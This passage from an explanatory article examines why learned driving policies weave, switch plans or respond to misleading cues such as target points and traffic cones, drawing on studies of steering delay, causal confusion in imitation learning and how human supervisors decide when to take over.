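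ω⁴ = v⁴ (k₁² + k₂² ω²)  and  τ = arctan(k₂ω / k₁) / ω

The first gives ω = 1.23 radians per second, or one full weave every 5.1 seconds. The second gives a delay of 0.92 seconds. At that frequency, the k₂ term makes the steering act 0.92 seconds earlier than it would from the offset alone. A delay of the same length cancels this lead. The steering then behaves like a spring with no damping, so the car weaves indefinitely.

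With shorter delays the weaving fades, and with longer ones it grows:

| Total delay | Size of each weave compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2% |
| 0.8 s | 52% |
| 0.92 s | 100% |
| 1.0 s | 141% |

As the delay increases, the steering becomes unstable with little warning. At half a second, a passenger would notice only a single correction, but at one second, each weave is about 40% larger than the last.

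A policy that returns to the centre faster can tolerate less delay. To make the response twice as fast, k₁ has to be four times as large and k₂ twice as large. The delay limit and the period of the weave then both halve. Higher speed also lowers the limit, because the same curvature produces more sideways acceleration:

| | Gentle correction | Correction twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ and k₂ | 0.0016 and 0.0028 | 0.0064 and 0.0056 |
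| Delay limit at 20 m/s | 0.92 s | 0.46 s |
| Time for one weave at that limit | 5.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Delay limit at 30 m/s | 0.52 s | 0.26 s |

These figures assume that the policy responds to an offset the same way at both speeds. Developers can avoid much of the problem by making corrections gentler as speed rises, but a learned policy will do this only if it learned to during training.

### Where the delay comes from

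*openpilot 0.9.9* lists several parts of the total delay, including the time the software takes to process the images, the delay before the steering motor acts, and the lag as the steering responds. It adds that the total differs between car models and even between individual cars of the same model. comma.ai therefore wrote software that estimates the delay while the car is driving, and switched it on in the following release, *openpilot 0.10*. The same policy may hold its lane in one car and weave in another with slower steering. *Exploring optimal feedback delays of lane-keeping controller* (Li, Takács and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed model than the simple one above, with two separate delays in the loop.

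The steering mechanism alone can take up a large part of the limit. In *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a steering lag of 0.3 seconds, travelling at 10 metres per second in a 3.5-metre lane. They added a safeguard that changes the steering only when the car would otherwise leave its lane. A version of the safeguard designed without accounting for lag worked when the steering responded immediately, but failed when the lag was included.

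Their solution was to apply the safeguard to a predicted state of the car. If *x* is the state (position and heading) and ξ is the lag, the prediction is *x* + ξ*x′*, the state the car would reach after time ξ if it kept changing at the present rate. With a lag of 0.3 seconds, a car 0.3 metres left of centre and moving left at 0.5 metres per second counts as 0.45 metres left. With this change the simulated car stayed in its lane. But the road was straight, and the safeguard used the exact lag, which software in a real car can only estimate.

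An experiment with model cars shows what happens when the correction for delay is wrong. In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) trained steering policies for one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre indoor track. A human drove the training laps in about 8.3 seconds each. The network took 24 milliseconds to turn an image into a steering command, and the researchers deliberately added more delay.

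At the speed of the training laps, the ordinary policy handled a total delay of 49 milliseconds but not one of 74. In 74 milliseconds, the car travelled 15 centimetres on a track only 70 to 80 centimetres wide. A full-sized car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds.

The researchers then trained policies to predict what the human would do slightly later, by pairing each image with the steering recorded 50, 100, 150 or 200 milliseconds afterwards instead of at the same moment. In the published version of the study, *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance of End-to-End Self-Driving*, the 50-millisecond policy could drive at the training speed with a delay of 74 milliseconds, and the 150-millisecond policy could do so with a delay of 124 milliseconds. But when the delay was only 24 milliseconds, the 100-millisecond policy could not complete a clean lap at any speed,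 because it turned too early. A developer who corrects for delay therefore has to know how long the delay is.

The added delay also meant fewer decisions per second, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Infrequent decisions can cause weaving by themselves, because each command lasts too long and the car overshoots.

Driving slower can also make a test harder. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained policies on laps of about 15 seconds, then tested them on laps of about 24 seconds. One policy had 2 collisions in ten laps at the faster speed and 16 at the slower one. It had learned to turn early, as a fast driver must, so at low speed it cut into the inside wall. A strange movement during a slow test can therefore come from the test's low speed, and a policy that drives well slowly may still fail at higher speed. These policies predicted only steering from the camera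 image. Policies that output a path should be less affected, because the best path changes little with speed.

### Friction and dead zones

Real steering has friction, and often a *dead zone* in which a small command has no effect. The simple model leaves these out, so its steering follows every command, however small. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) measured the power steering of a production car and found a dead zone in its response to torque commands. The same torque also turned the wheel to different angles at different speeds.

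Suppose a steering system ignores corrections smaller than half a degree at the steering wheel. With the gentle correction above, a typical car could then be up to about 13 centimetres off centre before the steering responded.

Friction can also cause a weave that neither fades nor grows. Many steering controllers add up the remaining error over time and push harder the longer it lasts. If friction holds the wheel still, the push builds up until the wheel breaks free and turns slightly too far, then builds up in the other direction. The wheel moves back and forth by a small, fairly constant amount, even if the policy's commands are steady.

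A wobble can have a cause outside the learned policy. *openpilot 0.10* lists a fix that eliminated steering wheel oscillation on the motorway in one group of Hyundai cars, and another that reduced overshoot at high speed in the Ford Bronco Sport. Both fixes were in the code that connects openpilot to particular cars, so retraining the policy to stop the Hyundai wobble would probably have meant working on the wrong part.

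### What smoothing cures

The obvious treatment for a wobbling wheel is to smooth the commands. The simplest smoother is a first-order filter, which moves its output *u_f* towards the policy's command *u* at a rate set by a time constant *T*:

u_f′ = (u − u_f) / T

With *T* = 0.3 seconds, the filter's output covers 63% of a sudden change in 0.3 seconds and 95% in 0.9 seconds. If the policy's commands flicker five times a second, the filter reduces the flicker to about a tenth of its size. The filter works well against rapid plan switching and camera noise, and it would lower the whiteness of the commands.

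But a filter can make slow weaving worse. At one weave every 5.1 seconds, it reduces the size of the steering commands by only 6% but delays them by almost 0.3 seconds. For the gentle correction at 20 metres per second, the filter cuts the limit on delay from all other sources by 28%, from 0.92 to 0.66 seconds, and for the faster correction by 48%, from 0.46 to 0.24 seconds.

With the gentle correction, a delay of 0.8 seconds and no filter, each weave is half the size of the one before. Adding the filter to remove a slight tremble lowers the longest delay the car can tolerate to 0.66 seconds, so the weaves grow instead. The car is now more dangerous, even though the steering wheel turns more smoothly. *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023) describes the same effect from lag in the steering motor, which reduces the stability margin and often leads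 to oscillation.

A fixed filter also treats necessary and unnecessary changes alike. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, tried to separate the two with their Policy Inertia Controller, an early method for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It works with policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as changing lane or speeding up. At each step, it mixes the policy's own choice with a repeat of the last action:

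π(a | s, a_prev) = μ · [a = a_prev] + (1 − μ) · π_core(a | s)

Here π_core is the original policy, and the square bracket equals 1 if *a* is the previous action and 0 otherwise. If μ is 0.8 and the original policy has a 60% chance of changing its action, that chance falls to 12%. A second network learns to set μ from the situation and the previous action, with the same goal as the original policy.

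In four simulated driving tasks (changing lanes, merging, crossing a junction and overtaking on a two-way road), it changed actions much less often than two standard methods and earned similar rewards. In one overtaking run, the controller set μ high when the original policy favoured an unnecessary move to the right, then set it low a little later when a move to the left was useful.

Simpler methods worked less well. A fixed penalty for every change of action reduced switching on the two-way road but backfired at the junction. Forcing μ to stay above a high minimum also reduced switching, but the car drove worse. Like a filter, a high μ delays the car's response. If μ stayed at 0.8 when a change was clearly needed, the car would wait four extra decisions on average before making it.

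The paper also proves that for any original policy, some μ doesn't increase switching or reduce reward. This guarantee is weak because μ = 0 always satisfies it by leaving the policy unchanged. The driving results are better evidence, although they come from a simple simulator with no steering motor and only a few possible actions.

comma.ai has more recently relied less on filtering the output. Since version 0.9.7, the policy has received the curvature of its recent path as an input, which made steering smoother and more accurate, according to *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.7*. In *openpilot 0.10*, the planned path starts from the car's current position and converges on the lane centre. Earlier versions predicted where a human would be, and a separate optimiser, which needed careful tuning, computed a path there. On some cars, comma.ai's safety code also limits how hard and how suddenly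 the system may steer. The release notes don't report how much each change reduced weaving.

### Warning signs that smoothing removes

The steering mechanism already hides some rapid plan switching from a supervisor, and a filter hides more. The supervisor may then not notice the switching until the system follows one plan long enough to turn the car.

The filter also makes a wrong turn look milder at the start. If a sudden wrong command arrives at 20 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres in the first 0.3 seconds, and by then the wheel has received only 63% of the command. The supervisor has a gentler movement to correct, but the cue that something is wrong is weaker and comes later. Smoothing can also delay a necessary reaction. The same trade-off applies to braking, which Uber's test software held back for a second, by design, before a fatal crash in 2018.

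Developers can keep the filter for comfort and still detect problems by recording the policy's commands before and after the filter. If the raw commands fluctuate rapidly while the filtered ones are steady, the filter is masking a problem. If the wheel wobbles even though the raw commands are steady, the cause is more likely to be in the steering.

### When weaving is benign

From the driver's seat, these causes are hard to tell apart. In the forum thread *Weird FSD steering of CT on interstate*, started by Mwhusa, a Tesla Cybertruck owner describes the truck rocking from side to side in its lane in fast, heavy traffic. The oscillation became so bad that the owner took over, and it later returned on other roads at speeds above 45 mph. The delay model predicts trouble that appears only above a certain speed. Another owner's steering wheel swung toward one lane and then the other where a new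 road widened, and the problem was gone the next day, which sounds more like plan switching. Others had no trouble. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the thread timed the oscillations.

The timing and location of the movements would help distinguish weaving caused by delay from plan switching. Weaving has a fairly regular period and can happen on an empty, straight road. Plan switching should be less regular and should cluster where the car has a choice, such as at junctions and lane changes.

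How quickly the weaves fade indicates how close the car's steering delay is to the limit. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car 40 centimetres off course, and the following swings to the same side measure 20, 10 and 5 centimetres. The car never comes near the lane line, so the movement is harmless on that occasion. But in the model above, weaves that halve each time mean a delay of about 0.8 seconds against a limit of 0.92. An overloaded computer or a slower steering motor could add enough delay to reach that limit. Driving at 50 mph instead of 45 would lower the limit to 0.8 seconds, and the weaves would stop fading.

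A small weave that fades does not prove that a large one will. In *Safe Lane-Keeping With Feedback Delay*, Vörös, Takács and Orosz (2023) analysed a lane-keeping controller with settings that are stable according to the usual calculation, which assumes small movements. They found that with some of these settings, the car recovers from a disturbance below a certain size but goes into undesired oscillations after a larger one. Tests with a real car confirmed that some settings were much more sensitive to disturbances than others. Such a threshold can arise, for example, when the steering motor keeps up with small corrections but reaches its maximum speed in large ones, which adds delay when the car can least tolerate it.

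A weave of a few centimetres caused by friction in the steering may never fade, but it can be benign if it stays that size at every speed the car is allowed to drive. A weave that fades at 45 mph is not benign if it grows at 70 mph and the car is allowed to drive that fast. A developer can find out which kind a car has by pushing it further and further off course in simulation, raising the speed and adding delay until the weaves stop fading. The car has enough margin if this happens only well beyond the top permitted speed, the delay of the slowest steering in the fleet and the largest disturbance the car is likely to meet.

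## How a policy learns to respond to the wrong cue

A car that keeps to one plan and doesn't weave can still move strangely because its policy is responding to the wrong cue. In recordings of human driving, many cues accompany the driver's action without causing it. A policy can use such a cue to predict the driver's actions, and it will drive well as long as the cue and the real cause appear together. This is usually called *causal confusion*, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019).

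### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imagined policies that learn when to brake. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the human driver closely on recordings. On the road, the policy trained with the dashboard visible brakes only when the indicator is already on.

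Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and a driver brakes for three seconds. The brake indicator is off only in the first of the 30 images, so a policy that follows the indicator gets every braking decision right except the first, the decision to start braking. When this policy drives, the indicator stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the indicator comes on, so the car never slows down.

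Imitation teaches a policy p(*a* | *x*), the probability that the driver took action *a* when the input was *x*. Safe driving depends on p(*a* | do(*x*)), the probability that the driver would take action *a* if someone set *x* by hand. In the recordings, the probability of braking when the indicator is on is close to 1. If an engineer switched the indicator on, the driver would brake no more often than usual. For a pedestrian in the road, both probabilities are high, because the pedestrian causes the braking.

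De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games. They compared two policies that were identical except that one also received the previous action as an input. The policy with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's moves better but scored lower when it played.

They also reprint results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies with the same network saw overhead images of the road, and one also received the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision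 counts varied widely, but this policy did worse on every measure of driving.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one policy to work with any subset of its inputs hidden. To find the inputs that mattered, they then ran the policy with different subsets, or asked an expert about the situations where the subsets led to the most different actions. A policy with *n* inputs has 2^*n* subsets, over a million for 20 inputs, so the method samples them instead of trying each one. It also needs separate inputs to hide, and a camera image isn't already divided into "pedestrian" and "indicator light". For a car, trying out subsets means letting some bad policies drive, which is only practical in simulation.

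### Repeating the last action

The most common misleading cue may be the driver's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, called this the *copycat problem* and explained it with a car at a red light. The driver brakes until the light turns green, then accelerates, so a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the driver switches from braking to accelerating.

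If the car waits for 30 seconds and then drives for 30, at ten decisions a second, the copying policy gets 599 of 600 decisions right. A policy that watches the light but misreads 1% of the images makes about six errors. It therefore scores worse on the recording, even though the copying policy would never set off.

According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when actions change slowly and the policy can infer the last action from its inputs. Both conditions hold in driving. Two successive camera images show how the car was moving, and therefore roughly what the driver was doing. Developers can't simply discard the earlier images, because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are going.

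The experiments used six simulated robots, not cars. A small network learned to predict each action from the previous nine. On every task, the imitating policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was about eight times smaller. A walking robot fell over because one knee kept repeating its last movement, and some running robots never started.

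Wen and colleagues then added a second network that tries to guess the previous action from the policy's internal representation *e_t*. The policy's training rewards it for making this guess fail. The second network also receives the correct current action, so the policy is maximising the uncertainty

H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t)

Because *a_t* is given, the policy can keep information about the last action that also helps choose the next one without penalty, and only has to discard the rest. The full method also limits how much information *e_t* can carry. It raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator.

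On the hopping robot, a version with only the second network predicted the demonstrator's actions about ten times less accurately than plain imitation, yet received more than twice the reward. But Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the policy worked from images, as most driving policies do. In the same study, the method of de Haan and colleagues couldn't run on two of the six tasks and scored below plain imitation on the other four.

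A simpler remedy is to hide information about the past during part of the training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving policy whose developers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. However, the policy may find a substitute for the hidden information. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy that was not given the last speed command relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

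### Failing to restart after a stop

A policy that sees only one image at a time can still make a similar mistake if it receives the car's speed. In recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still for the next tenth of a second. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues found that policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the researchers called the *inertia problem*.

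In one study, researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a program in CARLA, a driving simulator. They counted a restart failure when the car ran out of time on a route and had stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures grew with more training data. In a town and weather absent from the training data, with no other traffic, the 10-hour policy ran out of time on 4% of routes and the 100-hour policy on 42%.

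Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the extra hours of data, which mostly repeated common situations, including standing still. In the same new town but in familiar weather, timeouts on the empty streets fell from 13% to 8% with more data. In the new town and weather, the 100-hour policy drove through 78% of red lights, against 64% for the 10-hour policy, so it was not simply more cautious.

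The researchers kept the speed input because the policy needs it to control the car's speed, but they also trained the network to estimate speed from the image so that it would learn visual cues such as a free road ahead or a green light. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The car still sometimes failed to restart after stopping.

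Chance also affects which habits a policy learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies on the same data with different random seeds. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop where there was no danger. Retraining a policy may therefore remove one strange movement and introduce another.

If a policy keeps a car stopped at a green light because the car is already stationary, it may also keep the car stopped on a railway crossing. A fault that seems merely annoying at the light could be dangerous there.

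### Steering towards the next navigation point

The clearest example of a cue that helps in one place and causes danger in another is the *target point*. Many policies tested in CARLA receive the route as a series of these points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The demonstrator always drives through the next point, so a policy can predict the demonstrator's path well by heading for it.

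Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained two versions of a policy called TransFuser in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, one that received target points and one that received only commands such as "turn right". In towns that neither had trained on, the version with target points completed 84% of the route on average, against 56% for the version with commands. The version with commands strayed far from the route 0.86 times per kilometre, and the version with target points never did.

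The policy had no training in recovering from steering errors but, surprisingly, did not drift. To find out why, the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then stretched towards the nearest target point, whatever the road looked like. When the point was close, this brought the car back to the middle of the lane and cancelled the accumulated error. When the point was far away, beyond a turn, the path cut across the turn and into the opposing lane. In one such case, the network's map of the road was quite accurate, but the path did not follow it.

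A simple calculation shows how much the distance matters. Suppose a car in the middle of its lane heads straight for a target point on a bend of radius *R*. If the point is *d* metres away, the car's path leaves the lane centre by up to about *d*²/(8*R*). A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. With a radius of 100 metres:

| Distance to the point | Largest distance from the lane centre | Result |
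|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.1 m | Hardly visible |
| 20 m | 0.5 m | Off centre, but in the lane |
| 30 m | 1.1 m | Over the line |
| 50 m | 3.1 m | Almost a full lane away |

The policy does the same thing in every row. On a straight road, it would keep the car centred at all four distances. Where traffic drives on the right, a car that cuts a left-hand bend this way enters the oncoming lane.

Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's design. TransFuser averaged its description of the surroundings into one summary before planning a path, which discarded much of the information about where things were. They replaced the averaging with a component that can look up particular places, and collisions with fixed objects, which in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, which teach recovery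 directly, reduced the rate to 0.10.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* notes in its conclusion that its tests stayed below 35 km/h and that CARLA's target points are accurately mapped. On a real road, if the map placed a point a metre to one side, the habit that normally centres the car would pull it a metre off centre.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a later version of TransFuser, even though its improved component gave it a better view of the scene. If the target point was in the next lane, the car steered aggressively towards it and ignored other traffic, even in clear weather on open roads. They attributed this to the use of a single point, which gives too little information about the route, and to the network receiving that point only at the last stage of planning.

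Moving the point to an earlier stage raised the policy's score on long routes from 34 to 41 out of 100, and supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42. Most kinds of error became rarer, but the car strayed from the route more often because it no longer snapped back to the target points. A developer who removes this shortcut therefore has to teach the policy another way to recover.

### Larger models that describe what they see

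Newer driving policies often include a large language model that describes the scene and the reasons for a manoeuvre. One might expect this to prevent causal confusion, since a policy that writes "stopped car ahead" has evidently registered the right cue. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Alpamayo-1.5, a recent NVIDIA model of this kind.

Researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58% of the planned paths ran into it. Some of those obstacles were too close for any policy to stop in time, but most were not. A simple classifier that read the model's internal representation of the images could tell almost perfectly whether an obstacle was there, so the information was available but had little effect on the plan.

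The plan depended mainly on the car's recent speed. When the researchers removed the record of the car's recent motion, the planned distance along the road changed about ten times as much as when they blanked out the cameras. The model's written reasoning had even less influence. When a stopped car ahead was turned from lengthwise to sideways, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

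The failure persisted in closed loop. In 24 simulated scenes, the car ahead stopped and the policy had to brake to avoid it. The policy drove about 2 metres per second slower than when the other car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 scenes. When the researchers gave the planner the stopped car's exact position and pushed its path towards stopping short, it avoided all 13 collisions, so the model could produce the right braking. A version of this correction that relied on the model's internal signals worked in some simulated scenes, but in others it could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one.

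All the obstacles were simulated, so these figures are not crash rates for real roads. Cercola and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the model, so their results don't show whether size helps. They found a similar pattern in Senna, another model that uses language. Senna's output was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was in the way, although its text often mentioned the vehicle. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) likewise concludes that better driving scores from such models may reflect either causal reasoning or new shortcuts through language.

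Ordinary tests easily miss this failure because human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a few such images in the whole nuScenes dataset.

### Closed-loop training and other remedies

Training in closed loop should help, because the policy is then trained on the results of its own actions. A policy that waited for the brake indicator would crash in the simulator and lose reward. In support of this, Wen and colleagues found that a walking robot's reward rose to 2,170, close to the demonstrator's, when an expert repeatedly corrected the policy in situations it had reached itself.

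The recent evidence for driving is promising but less direct. *DriveMLP* (2026) argues for reinforcement learning partly because an existing planner, trained only on recordings, lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop tests when given extra information about the car's own motion. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), further training in a learned simulator substantially reduced collisions. But the test was also in simulation, and a lower collision rate doesn't show which cues the policy now uses.

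Closed-loop training can expose a cue only if the cue sometimes misleads the policy in the simulator. It can also introduce new misleading cues. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that image distortions in comma.ai's first simulator grew with the car's displacement, so the policy could exploit them. When they tested the company's later, learned simulator by moving the simulated car half a metre sideways, the generated video showed a smaller shift.

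Other researchers try to correct the training itself. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use a standard formula from causal statistics:

p(a | do(x)) = Σ_z p(a | x, z) · p(z)

Here *z* is the driving context, such as waiting in a queue. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall rather than by how often it occurs with the cue *x*. For example, if low speed mostly occurs in queues, the queue no longer dominates what the policy learns about low speed. Tang and colleagues report that their policy coped better with situations designed to cause confusion. But the method takes its contexts from the training data, so it can't correct for contexts missing from that data.

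*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) separates the part of the network that processes the scene from the part that processes the car's own motion. With this change, the policy relied less on information about the car's motion, but the main results come from open-loop tests.

### Why the movement itself says so little

Plan switching and weaving usually produce a visible pattern, such as the steering wheel moving back and forth, but a policy that responds to the wrong cue may steer smoothly and by the right amount nearly all the time. Any odd movement it does make can be small and even look careful.

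Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, studied a planner that was among the best on standard tests in the CARLA driving simulator. The planner receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so they could edit a scene one object at a time. When they moved roadworks to the opposite lane or beside the road, the planner still steered around them as if they were in its own lane. When they left the roadworks in the car's lane but removed the traffic cones, it planned a path straight into the roadworks, despite the large warning sign. The planner had learned to respond to cones because CARLA's roadworks always had them.

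The unnecessary swerve and the crash both happen because the policy responds to cones instead of obstacles. A passenger who saw only the swerve would probably call it overcautious, but the same policy would crash into an obstacle without cones. Drivers who link phantom braking to shadows may be describing a similar problem, since a policy that brakes for a dark patch on the road may also fail to brake for a pale obstacle.

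The size of the movement is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which depends on where either the cue or its usual cause appears without the other. A supervisor can't see the target points and usually can't tell which object the policy responded to. More hours of uneventful driving don't reveal this either, because the cue and the cause nearly always appear together on ordinary roads. To separate them, a developer has to change one and leave the other in place.

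## How drivers and safety operators judge a strange movement

A supervisor who feels the steering wheel twitch may have about a second to decide whether to take over. They can see the road and remember how the car has behaved before, but they don't know which cue the policy responded to or whether its plan has just switched.

### A rule for taking over

Let *p* be the chance that a movement leads to a crash if the supervisor does nothing. A crash costs C_miss, and taking over when no crash was coming costs C_needless. The supervisor should take over when

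p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_needless

which is the same as p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_miss). If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a needless takeover, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

At that threshold, a supervisor makes about 1,000 needless takeovers for each crash they prevent. A driver who has made hundreds of needless takeovers may therefore still be judging well.

The ratio of 1,000 is only an example. The real ratio may be much higher, since a needless takeover on a quiet road causes only a moment's annoyance and a crash can kill someone. But takeovers don't always work. If they prevent only half of the crashes, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. A takeover can also cause a crash, for instance when a startled driver jerks the wheel. If one needless takeover in 1,000 did so, the average harm from a needless takeover would double, and the threshold would double again to 0.4%,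 which is still very low.

Because *p* depends on the traffic, the rule covers only how dangerous a movement is where it happens, not what caused it. A driver who rightly doesn't intervene when the car swerves on an empty road should still report the swerve afterwards.

### Looking for a reason

Drivers don't calculate *p* while driving, so they rely on other signs. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early test version of FSD. These cars ran older software that still contained hand-written rules, but some of the movements sound like those of learned systems. One driver described the wheel "squirming" back and forth as the car approached a junction.

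Another driver said unnecessary wiggles made them anxious "because you think there's something I didn't see", such as a cat running out. A third driver's car swerved hard enough to bend their wrist and pull their arm off the armrest. This driver saved the dashcam video and searched it for a person or animal they might have missed, but found nothing.

Professionals react similarly. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. When the system signalled them to take over and they could see no cause, they looked for one. One of them said, "So maybe I missed something."

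Human drivers usually have a reason when they swerve, so it is natural to infer that a self-driving car also swerved for a reason. The reliability of that inference depends on how often the car swerves needlessly. Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 contains a hazard that the driver has missed, and the car swerves for 90% of these hazards. If the car also swerves needlessly on one stretch in 1,000, about 8% of its swerves are responses to a real hazard. If it swerves needlessly on only one stretch in 10,000, the figure is nearly half.

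Either figure is far above 0.1%, but that doesn't settle what to do, because the rule depends on taking over being the safe choice. A driver who forces the car straight on may hit a cyclist it was avoiding, while one who lets a faulty swerve continue may hit the car in the next lane. The driver who worried about cats also worried that someone who overcorrects could swerve into another car.

Dashcam video that shows nothing in front of the car rules out an animal there, but the movement could still have been caused by a shadow, a badly placed map point or a delay in the steering. A person watching the video wouldn't see any of these as a reason for the movement.

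### Comparing the car with a human driver

Several of the drivers whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed took over when the car did something they would not have done themselves. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found signs of the same habit in recordings of real driving. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two-thirds of the takeovers were in cars running the manufacturer's assistance system, and the rest were in cars running comma.ai's openpilot.

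Wang and Zhou measured *looming*, the speed at which a car closes on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. A car that is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 2 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second. They fitted a model to how people braked just after taking over, then used it to estimate what the looming would have been in the second before if a human had been driving. For every 0.01 per second by which the actual looming exceeded this estimate, the odds of the system disengaging in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

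The effect is consistent but doesn't predict much by itself. Given one moment that led to a takeover and one that did not, a model without this measure ranked them correctly 75.6% of the time, and adding it raised the figure to 76.5%.

Comparing the car with a human driver is a good way to judge late braking, but it often misses a policy that responds to the wrong cue, because such a policy usually drives much as a human would.

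Drivers also take over for reasons other than danger, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how many movements were dangerous. One Tesla owner switched FSD off near someone with a dog. She thought the car probably wouldn't hit them, but a clumsy turn would have embarrassed her. The Dutch assessors took over 43 times without a request from the system, and often said they did so to keep up with traffic.

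Other drivers took over because they didn't want to find out what would happen. One had to steer away from what looked like a head-on collision at 40 miles an hour, although they thought the car would have corrected itself. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. The drivers were still right under the rule, because a driver who is 95% sure that the car will recover faces a 5% chance of a crash, which is fifty times the threshold.

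### How familiarity changes the estimate

Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. The drivers' confidence grew with repeated use, especially after events they regarded as "saves". One said the car had swerved to avoid a vehicle running a red light. Another said it sometimes slowed for pedestrians the driver had not yet noticed.

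Experiences like these can change how a driver interprets the next unexplained movement. A driver who has often noticed a pedestrian only after the car slowed may assume that this slowdown has a good reason too. The thought that the car had detected something alarmed the driver who imagined a cat, but the same thought can also reassure a driver.

One participant described junctions that they had driven through "a hundred times". The car drove the same way 98 of those times, and then "out of the blue" it did something different. If one in twenty of these unusual movements would end in a crash when nobody stepped in, each pass through the junction would carry a 0.1% chance of a crash, which is already at the threshold. Once the car has started an unusual movement, the chance rises to 5%.

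A driver's experience can rarely show that a junction is below the threshold. After 100 passes without trouble, the true rate of trouble could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.1%, the driver would need about 3,000 uneventful passes, or more than four years at two a day. Software updates restart the count. One participant said they had to rebuild their trust after each update by relearning what the car could do.

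Familiarity also reduces attention. One participant fell asleep for a few seconds on a motorway, and another said that on long drives you could "zone out". Several participants became more alert, at least for a while, after an unexpected manoeuvre. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees stopped using the system for about a month after it braked from 80 to 40 miles an hour with cars behind. Both groups came largely from Tesla owners' online communities, and 15 of the 17 FSD users had the system on for at least 90% of their driving, so people who had given up on it were probably underrepresented.

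### What companies ask of safety drivers

Safety drivers are paid to supervise the car, and their employers influence how readily they take over. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. One said their company wanted them to be less sensitive, because a driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble never learns what the car would have done. Another had a manager who insisted on prompt takeovers and told drivers not to test the car's limits. A third sometimes let odd behaviour continue on an empty road out of curiosity, but admitted that they shouldn't.

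If seeing the whole fault has a value *V* to the developer, the rule becomes:

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_needless + V

If *V* is worth as much as nine needless takeovers, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. The company gains *V*, but much of C_miss falls on the driver, who may be hurt, lose licence points or lose their job. Eight of the 26 said their company punished or dismissed drivers over accidents.

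The drivers followed company guidance mainly when little was at stake. When they felt in danger, they took over by instinct, and 21 of the 26 preferred to do so even if the car might be right. One said he would keep overriding the car even after he had turned out to be wrong many times.

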